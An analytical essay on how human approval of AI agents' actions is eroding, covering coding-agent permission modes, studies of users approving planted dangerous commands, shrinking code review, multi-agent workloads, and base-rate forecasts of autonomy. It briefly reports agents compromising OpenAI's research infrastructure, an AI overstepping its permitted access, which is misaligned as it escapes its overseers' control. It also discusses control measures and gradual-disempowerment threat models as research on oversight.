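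Company heads made similar claims in 2021, in Tech Brew's *What we get wrong about machines taking our jobs, part 2*. "You can never eliminate the human from the loop," said Elliot Katz, whose company sold software for driving forklifts remotely. Colin Guinn, who once ran the drone maker DJI's North American business, said that humans would not be fully out of the loop in drone flights at any point in the next decade. His prediction runs to 2031, but very little human involvement would satisfy it. Guinn estimated that on 90 percent of commercial drone flights, the pilot did little more than load a flight plan, press a button and watch. Tech Brew expected that one operator would supervise many machines, but that there would always be an operator.

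The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists, set a much stricter standard in a 2024 statement. It demanded that people explicitly approve, and take part in, any copying or self-improvement by an AI system, but it did not predict that they would.

By 2026 people inside the AI companies were describing looser human oversight. In September OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) stated that people still set the company's research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. This leaves open who approves the thousands of steps in between. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) collected franker statements. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, described a final stage of AI adoption in which hundreds or thousands of agents run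 while "you steer by intent and monitor by exception". Cherny placed Anthropic one stage before this. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

Others think this outcome is avoidable. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can deliberately choose how much autonomy an agent has, and that its abilities don't make that level inevitable. If so, a developer could build a highly capable agent that still waits for approval.

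### How a coding agent asks for approval

By default, Claude Code used to request approval before every file change and every command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). The programmer could approve, refuse, or tell the agent not to ask again about that kind of command. Another setting, whose name includes the word "dangerously", turned off all the requests.

A user who turns on auto-approve, which lets the agent act without confirmation, moves from being in the loop to being on the loop, but stays on the loop only while monitoring the agent.

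Several arrangements fall between these two. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent first presents its full plan, which the user edits or approves as a whole. Users of Anthropic's apps can also set permissions by type of action. In Anthropic's example, a user lets the agent read a calendar freely but wants to approve each invitation before it is sent. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works freely inside a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it asks before it edits files outside its workspace or runs a command that needs the network. It must also ask before using another app in a way the app has labelled destructive.

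### Anthropic's study of February 2026

The most detailed public record of how people supervise agents is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). It draws on Claude Code sessions, which Anthropic can follow from start to finish, and a sample of 998,481 individual tool calls by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. To protect privacy, the researchers had Claude, the company's AI model, classify the conversations instead of reading them themselves.

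Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approve in about 20 percent of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Anthropic interprets the gradual rise as growing trust, and adds that some users may simply have been changing a default they disliked. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time of the study averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing than others to auto-approve from the beginning, in which case the rise partly reflects which users stayed rather than changes in their behavior.

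Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with about 5 percent for new users. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks something or is interrupted. Anthropic argues that new users interrupt less because they can refuse a step when the agent asks, whereas experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong. The company acknowledges that experienced users may also be giving the agent harder tasks.

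The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* played down the increase in interruptions by experienced users, saying they "don't intervene much more often". Roughly 91 percent of their turns still ran without interruption. Not every interruption was a correction. In 32 percent of cases the user was correcting the agent or supplying missing technical details, but in 17 percent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 percent the user had already got enough help.

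Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic inferred that its models could already work alone for longer than users let them. The median turn, however, lasted only about 45 seconds, and a turn's length doesn't show whether the user was watching.

The agent also stopped itself. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. The most common reason, in 35 percent of stops, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Only 11 percent of stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. These stops are a form of exception handling, so they miss any mistake the agent doesn't recognise. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude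 may not be stopping at the right moments.

Anthropic sells the agent and benefits if people trust it to work alone. The figures on auto-approve and interruptions also cover only one product, which people use overwhelmingly for programming. Anthropic's own staff moved in a different direction from its customers. From August to December 2025, their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Less intervention may mean either that users have stopped looking or that there is less to correct.

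### What the approvals were worth

Six months later Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approved 97 percent of the agent's requests. A quarter of sessions started with the requests turned off. About half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command.

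Anthropic takes the 97 percent approval rate as a sign that many users click without reading. The rate alone is weak evidence of this, since most requests are harmless and a reviewer that examines every request can evidently approve an even larger share. OpenAI had a separate AI agent review the actions for which Codex needed permission, and OpenAI says the agent approved 99.1 percent of them in the company's internal use.

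Planting a known error is a better test, and Anthropic paid for a study that did this. A research firm hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew was a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused 6 that the check had let through.

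The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if it was damaged, so real programmers may do better. The commands were also meant to be obviously dangerous, which may have made them easier for the automated check to catch. But the error rate was so high that it would have to be much lower for step-by-step approval to look like real protection. Many users of coding agents had approved each action only nominally.

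Anthropic then made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, starting on 14 August 2026. In this mode, the automated check reviews each action before it takes effect. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent returns to asking for approval each time. Large business customers had to turn the mode on themselves at first. In October the company said it would make auto mode the default in most of its Claude apps. With OpenAI's version, Codex sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often than under manual approval, according to OpenAI.

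Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the planted commands, because users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

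### Code review when output doubles

People can review an agent's code after it is finished, as well as approve the agent's steps along the way. Finished code usually goes into a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague can read and comment on before it joins the main program. A company could therefore let agents write code unattended and still have a person examine every change.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 its technology chief told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. They roughly managed it in ten months. Total volume grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, because more people were also contributing, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. Each reviewer's load therefore doubled, and the way the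 company checked changes shifted:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of code that people examined fell because there was so much more code, not because people stopped reading it. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Changes labelled as AI-written were just as likely to get a human review as other changes by the same author in the same month. They also drew about 9 percent more comments and took about 20 percent longer to get through review.

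The loss of human review had no obvious effect on code quality. Developers did not have to reverse a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The automated reviewers may have been a good substitute, the missing human reviews might not have caught much, or the harm may not have appeared yet. According to He and colleagues, their measures miss security incidents and code that will be hard to maintain. They studied one company, which was unusually keen on AI and gave developers unlimited use of it.

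Bodkin and colleagues found a similar trend in leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026. Output rose while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line of code, and the rate was far lower for accounts running fleets of automated agents. Comments are an imperfect measure of review, since a reviewer may read a change closely and have nothing to say. But the claim that a person reviews every change before it is used is clearly false for a growing share of software.

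### Payments, customer service and medicine

It is easy to let agents work alone on software, because a programmer can test the code by running it and can usually undo a bad change. Payments and medical decisions are harder to check and reverse, so human approval might last longer for them.

The usage records are much thinner outside software engineering, which made up nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's February sample. Customer service, sales, finance and online shopping each accounted for a few percent at most. The researchers had Claude score groups of similar actions from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, which suggests the agents were mostly following explicit instructions. Trading cryptocurrency for profit scored 7.7 for autonomy, and sorting customer service requests scored above 6.

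This fits the idea that people keep closer control in medicine than in customer service, but the evidence is weak. Fetching a record is different from deciding on treatment, and the researchers could not tell whether the trades involved real money. The trading score also counts against a simple rule that people keep approving actions wherever money is at stake.

Across all fields, 73 percent of tool calls appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8 percent appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. The 73 percent figure is probably too high, because the researchers found that Claude sometimes misclassified calls as having human involvement when there was none. But some companies may have a person review the work later, where Anthropic can't see it, which would raise the true figure.

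Human involvement also fell as tasks became harder, from 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks to 67 percent on the most complex, so people were not reserving their attention for the most difficult work. Anthropic suggests that this is because complex tasks have too many steps to approve one by one.

### One person and many agents

A programmer can watch a single agent work, but in early 2026 it became common to run several. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes a feature in which a lead agent splits a job among other agents, which coordinate with each other and research, write and test code at the same time. The user gives instructions to the lead agent and may never see most of what the others do.

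*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that by June, more than 10 percent of Codex users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. At OpenAI, the median employee who used Codex on a given day had agents working for a total of 2.5 hours, while the top 1 percent had about 71 hours of agent work a day, equivalent to three agents running around the clock. More than 60 percent of users ran two agents at once at some point in the day, up from less than half in mid-April, according to OpenAI figures in Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026).

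All these numbers come from OpenAI, which sells Codex, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex* points out. OpenAI's staff also have unlimited use of Codex, so the numbers show what is possible rather than what is typical.

Approving every step is impractical at that scale. If each agent asked for permission once every two minutes, 71 hours of agent work would produce about 2,100 requests, or one every 14 seconds of an eight-hour working day. Vorwerck (2026), writing for Anthropic in *Running auto mode in production*, likewise says that human review of each command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

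According to OpenAI, its research staff as a whole were using 3.1 working days of agent time for each day of human work by mid-August. Before June, the agents had worked fewer hours than the staff. But over the preceding six months, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

People also kept the power to shut systems down. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training and restored it with tighter restrictions. This was a minimal form of control, and OpenAI used it only after the damage was done.

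### Approving each step or watching the whole

Anthropic argues that a user who monitors an agent and can step in may supervise it better than one who approves every action. In its February study, the company advised governments not to require approval of each step, because such a rule would slow people down without necessarily making anyone safer. The EU's oversight duty for high-risk systems already allows a person to supervise without approving each action.

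The best evidence for this view is that people are bad at reviewing approval requests. The testers approved most of the dangerous commands and did worse as the number of requests grew. People seem to think harder about bigger decisions, since Claude Code users rejected 39 percent of the plans it showed them but only 3 percent of its individual requests. A user may reject a plan only because they prefer another approach, but the rejection suggests that they read it. An hour spent reviewing plans and results may therefore achieve more than an hour spent reviewing hundreds of small permissions.

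But people's poor record at approving commands doesn't prove that watching works. Anthropic's experiment compared people who approved commands with an automated check. It did not include people who watched an agent run and could interrupt it, so nobody knows whether they would have caught more than 13.6 percent. They may well have caught less, because an approval request shows the user the dangerous command and waits for an answer, while a watcher has to notice it among many others and react in time. Drivers and pilots find that kind of watching difficult with only one vehicle to supervise, and a user may have four agents running at once.

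Timing matters most for the few actions that nobody can undo. If only 0.8 percent of an agent's actions are irreversible, asking for approval of those alone would mean about one request per 125 actions, and a person could give each far more attention. Rarer requests might not be enough, though, because even early in their sessions the testers caught only about one dangerous command in six. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

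Both methods also depend on the person understanding the work. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Shen and Tamkin, which found that developers who learned a new programming library with AI's help were worse at understanding, reading and debugging code. They also quote an Anthropic employee who described days when everything breaks "and I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Someone in that position can click "approve" or "stop" but has little basis for choosing.

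They propose testing whether staff understand their work instead of counting their approvals. Independent auditors would choose a project and question the responsible staff for up to about ninety minutes, without letting them use AI to answer. If nobody on the team could explain an important part of the project, the company would have to pause any release that depended on it. A fairly small number of audits could expose a widespread problem. If staff failed to understand a quarter of their projects, auditing 17 chosen at random would have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. If they failed to understand one in twenty, the same chance would require 90 audits. No AI company is known to have adopted such audits.

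## Using the record to forecast how much autonomy AI agents will get

Forecasters often start from a base rate, which is how often or how quickly something happened in similar cases. The five older fields can supply a rough one for AI agents. For each dated claim that people would stay in control, the forecaster counts the years until a machine first did the work routinely without a person approving each case.

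| Prediction | Year | First removal of case-by-case human control | Years between | Share of the task affected | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending depends on character (Morgan) | 1912 | By 1995, when software began accepting mortgage risk | 83 at most | Ordinary cards, many personal loans, part of mortgage lending | Held for part of the task |
| Replacing the floor would ruin the stock market (brokers and dealers) | 1976 | 2006, at the New York Stock Exchange | 30 | Ordinary orders between the auctions | Held for part of the task |
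| A futures market needs a pit (Melamed) | 1977 | By 2010, when programs traded by themselves | 33 at most | Pits kept 1 percent of CME futures volume by 2015 | Failed |
| Airliners will always need a pilot aboard | 1981 | None | 45 so far | None | Open |
| Nobody can write the rules for a driver's left turn (Levy and Murnane) | 2004 | 2020, Waymo in Phoenix | 16 | About one American mile in 16,000 | Held for part of the task |
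| Cars that can drive anywhere won't arrive until 2075 (Shladover) | 2016 | None | 10 so far | None | Open |
| Safe autonomous reading is a long way off (the radiologists' societies) | 2020 | None known in routine use, though a chest X-ray program got a certificate in 2022 | 6 so far | None known | Open |

"Open" means the prediction has held so far but could still fail. "At most" means the change had happened by that year and may have come earlier. The claim about pilots has no single author, so it is dated from when the presidential task force accepted two-person crews.

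The gap between a prediction and its failure depends heavily on the start and end dates the forecaster chooses. Melamed's claim took 21 years to fail if the end date is 1998, when a screen-based exchange took Bund futures trading from London's pit. But people still typed many of those orders, so a later date could also be justified. Morgan spoke decades before a machine could have made a lending decision. A fairer start date for credit is 1958, when Fair, Isaac offered its scoring system to lenders, which cuts the gap from 83 years to 37.

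### Why the open cases count

A forecaster who leaves out the three open cases will overestimate how quickly humans are removed from the loop, just as someone who looks only at divorces will underestimate how long marriages last. If credit is counted from 1958, the other four cases took 116 years in total, or one removal every 29 years. But people also kept control for 61 years in the open cases. Including those years gives four removals in 177 years, or one every 44.

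The table also contains only predictions that people would stay in the loop. It omits predictions that automation would arrive sooner than it did, such as promises by Ford, Tesla and other companies of driverless cars by about 2020. A forecaster who studies only failed predictions that humans would always stay in the loop will tend to expect autonomy too early, as those companies did.

### Which cases resemble an AI agent

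If removals happen at a constant rate of *r* a year, the chance of at least one within *t* years is 1 − *e*^(−*rt*). The rate has probably changed as machines have improved, but the formula shows how much the answer depends on the reference class.

| Reference class | Removals | Years of human control | Chance of removal within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven claims | 4 | 177 | 11% |
| Trading and credit, where errors mostly cost money | 3 | 100 | 14% |
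| Aviation, radiology and driving, where errors can kill | 1 | 77 | 6% |
| Coding agents | 1 | 9 | 43% |

The last row runs from 2017, when Tse and Esposito wrote that AI could not function without humans in the loop, to August 2026, when Anthropic stopped making its coding agent ask for approval by default. This row is the closest match to other AI agents, but it is the weakest evidence because it rests on one case, picked after the outcome was known. Tse and Esposito also wanted people to handle only the exceptions, so they had not predicted that people would approve every step.

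No single class fits all agents. An agent that reorders printer paper belongs with the small loans, and one that adjusts a patient's medicine belongs with radiology. The table also gives only the date when the human check was first removed. Six years after Waymo opened its service in Phoenix, people still drive nearly all the miles driven in the United States. A forecast that most of a task will lose its human check therefore needs to allow more time than a forecast that some of it will.

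### The argument that change will be slow

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to adopt those products, and argue that adoption takes decades. Electric motors did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. By one estimate, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but they used it for at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

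Safety slows adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor earlier listed about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, and most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. They illustrate the danger of complex models with a sepsis detection program from the company Epic, which did well in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it partly relied on the diagnosis it was supposed to make.

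This account fits aviation and radiology well, but it doesn't predict that people will keep approving each action. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that such approval will either become a formality or make a product lose out to a less safe competitor. They expect people to keep control through audits, monitoring and automatic cut-outs, and more and more jobs to consist of controlling AI. A hospital could therefore take twenty years to adopt an agent and then never require a doctor to approve its actions.

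Some people had called radiologists the canary in the coal mine, the workers whose fate would warn everyone else. Gans argues that since radiologists are thriving, we should be more confident that AI won't displace other workers. If radiologists had lost their jobs, the cause might have been something other than AI, so their decline would have been a less reliable sign than their success.

### The argument that agents are different

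Radiology is poor evidence about other jobs because payment rules and insurance terms give American radiologists protections that most workers lack. Much less stops customers from replacing an accountant or a travel agent with a program. This objection is strong against Gans's conclusion about jobs, but weaker as a reason to dismiss radiology altogether. Software's trouble with unfamiliar scanners is a technical problem, and agents may well have similar problems in unfamiliar companies.

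Agents also reach users differently. An airline needs a regulator's permission to fly with a smaller crew, whereas Anthropic changed the default for many of its customers on a day it chose. One system can also do many jobs. A model that writes code can fill in a tax form or book a flight, so its maker doesn't have to start again for each task, whereas Waymo's software can't read a mammogram.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that making software available is different from getting people to use it. Much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so each one must learn by trial and error where an agent fails. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens accepts that adoption is slow where safety is at stake but thinks Narayanan and Kapoor still understate AI's impact. The case for fast adoption is strongest where users can give permission alone, bear most of the loss and can undo mistakes, as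 in much programming. It is weakest where someone else must grant permission, as with trading shares or reading scans, because agents there are subject to the same rules as older software.

### Competition and gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued more broadly in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state without any AI system rebelling. A company that replaces staff with cheaper and better AI gains an advantage, so its competitors have to follow. Governments and companies have served people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As that need shrinks, people have less power to reverse the change, even if most of them would like to.

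Trading is good evidence for the first step. Chicago's exchanges gave up their trading pits when electronic rivals threatened to take their business, even though the exchanges' own members worked in the pits. But aviation is evidence that the step is not inevitable. Airlines compete hard on cost, yet every large airliner still has two pilots because the rule requiring them applies to all competitors.

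Critics answer the argument the same way. Narayanan and Kapoor point to American meatpacking, mining and steamboats, where companies competed by neglecting safety until regulation made them bear the costs. They add that careless firms often lose. Among developers of self-driving cars, Cruise and Uber's unit had worse safety records than Waymo, and both dropped out. But four companies are a small sample, and the fourth, Tesla, which they also call aggressive, has since expanded.

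Another objection is that owners and voters keep the legal power to reverse a bad change, however little of the daily work they do. This is a good objection as long as somebody still understands the work well enough to recognize a bad change. Neither side has given a date or a threshold, so nobody can yet score the argument as they can Melamed's.

### What agents can do, and for how long

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes the best-known measure of agents' abilities. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour "time horizon" has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that the horizon measures difficulty, not how long an agent can act alone, and that an eight-hour horizon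 does not mean AI can do all jobs. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear measures of success, unlike most work.

Forecasts of this measure have recently been too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes guessing in January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for a new model, up from about five for the previous best model. The confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long.

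*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling every 3.6 months. The models did less well when the work needed judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of the tests useful. Even on this work, the newest models had risen in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar".

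Some doublings of the time horizon take more progress than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the early growth may therefore have been easier than the trend line suggests.

Figures from real work are much lower. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons at 80 percent success. He estimated a horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale for the leading models in September. That is 133 times the horizon OpenAI measured on its own staff's tasks, which implies that OpenAI's figure was about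 12 minutes. Naam derived the 26.7 hours from a general capability score, so the ratio is uncertain. Staff may also set some tasks that no agent could complete, lowering OpenAI's figure. But success on work that people actually assign is still the better guide to how often users must check an agent.

### How far forecasters disagree

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says he has changed his mind and now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. His main reason is AI's progress on well-defined problems in mathematics. He argues that such progress matters even more in AI research, where a company needs to know whether a new method works but not why.

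Two weeks later Patel interviewed Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI improves itself explosively within three years, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Patel's earlier interview with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu opened under the heading "AGI will take another 3 decades", so forecasters who expect slower progress seem to have shortened their timelines too.

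Researchers' forecasts about AI depend heavily on how the question is worded. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. The combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but the same chance for every occupation only by 2116. Both questions were about what would be feasible, not what people would adopt, and an occupation consists of tasks, so most of the 69-year gap must come from the wording. The answers also predate today's agents.

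### A forecast of capability is not a forecast of permission

None of these forecasts gives a date when people will stop approving what agents do. Susskind lists another economist's mistaken 2015 claim that a computer could not readily identify a bird from a fleeting glimpse. An app could do this that same year, and it didn't need anyone's permission. In breast screening, by contrast, software alone nearly matched two radiologists in a trial, but Swedish hospitals still have a person read every mammogram.

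People also sometimes give a system autonomy before it is reliable. Michigan let its fraud software accuse people without a human check, and most of those accusations were wrong. Many users of coding agents turned off approval requests although the agents still made serious mistakes. A forecaster who assumes that agents will get autonomy once they are reliable may therefore predict it too late as well as too early.

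AI companies treat capability and autonomy separately in their plans. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028 that works "under human supervision". Even if OpenAI meets that date, the researcher might run experiments with or without human approval.

Laws can change how much autonomy AI agents get, even if the agents' capabilities stay the same. The proposed loosening of Article 22 of the GDPR would give companies more freedom to let software decide alone. By contrast, a government that enacted the 2024 demand of the International Dialogues on AI Safety would keep people in the loop whenever an AI system copied or improved itself, however burdensome the check.

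### A worked forecast

Consider the prediction that humans will always approve an agent's payments. Read literally, it has already failed, because the models in Nof1's 2025 trial traded with real money and no human approval. A more useful question is whether approval will stop being normal:

*In any calendar quarter before the end of 2029, will more than half of the purchases that AI agents make for American consumers go through without a person approving that purchase?*

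For this question, confirming a particular basket counts as approval, but setting a spending limit in advance does not. Fixed-price subscriptions don't count as agents' purchases, because the agent chooses nothing. The answer comes from the first suitable figures that the Federal Reserve or a major card network publishes by 30 June 2030. If neither publishes any, the question is void, because scoring it "no" would treat a lack of data as evidence that people stayed in the loop.

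The threshold is based on the number of purchases. A threshold based on dollar value could give the opposite answer, because people might let agents buy groceries while still approving flights and furniture.

For a starting point, the rate from all seven claims gives a 7 percent chance over three years, and the rate from coding agents gives 28 percent. Suppose the forecaster chooses 20 percent, which is odds of 1 to 4, and then multiplies the odds for each consideration. A multiplier of 3 means that the evidence is three times as likely if the answer will be yes as if it will be no. These multipliers are invented to show the method:

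| Consideration | Odds multiplied by | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 20% |
| Cost | 3 | 43% |
| Liability | 0.5 | 27% |
| Trust | 1.5 | 36% |

Cost favours autonomy for small purchases. If an agent gets 1 percent of $20 orders wrong, each error wastes the full $20, and the user catches half the errors by checking, then each check saves 10 cents on average. Fifteen seconds of the user's time, at $20 an hour, costs about 8 cents. Checking would cost more than it saves if the agent made fewer mistakes or the shop gave refunds. At the same error rate, checking a $2,000 order saves an average of $10.

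Liability, by contrast, favors keeping confirmations, because a bank or shop that may have to refund a disputed purchase wants proof that the customer agreed to it. If a payment company promised to cover agents' mistakes, as the maker of IDx-DR did for its software, the multiplier could rise above 1.

The forecaster here gives more weight to what people do than to what they tell pollsters. People say in polls that they want a human check, which would support a multiplier below 1. But Waymo's ridership grew despite such answers, and experienced users of coding agents approve fewer steps individually.

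These considerations overlap, so multiplying them can count the same evidence twice. For instance, a promise to cover mistakes changes who is liable and also reduces the user's loss from an error. Someone who has already counted that reduction under cost should use a smaller multiplier for liability.

A new law could matter more than any of them. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that Congress requires consumers to confirm every purchase an agent makes, and that the law would cut the probability to 5 percent. If the forecast without the law is 36 percent, the overall forecast is 0.9 × 36 + 0.1 × 5, or about 33 percent.

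The choice of reference class still affects the forecast most. With the same three multipliers and no new law, a forecaster who starts from all seven claims ends at 14 percent, while one who starts from coding agents ends at 47 percent.
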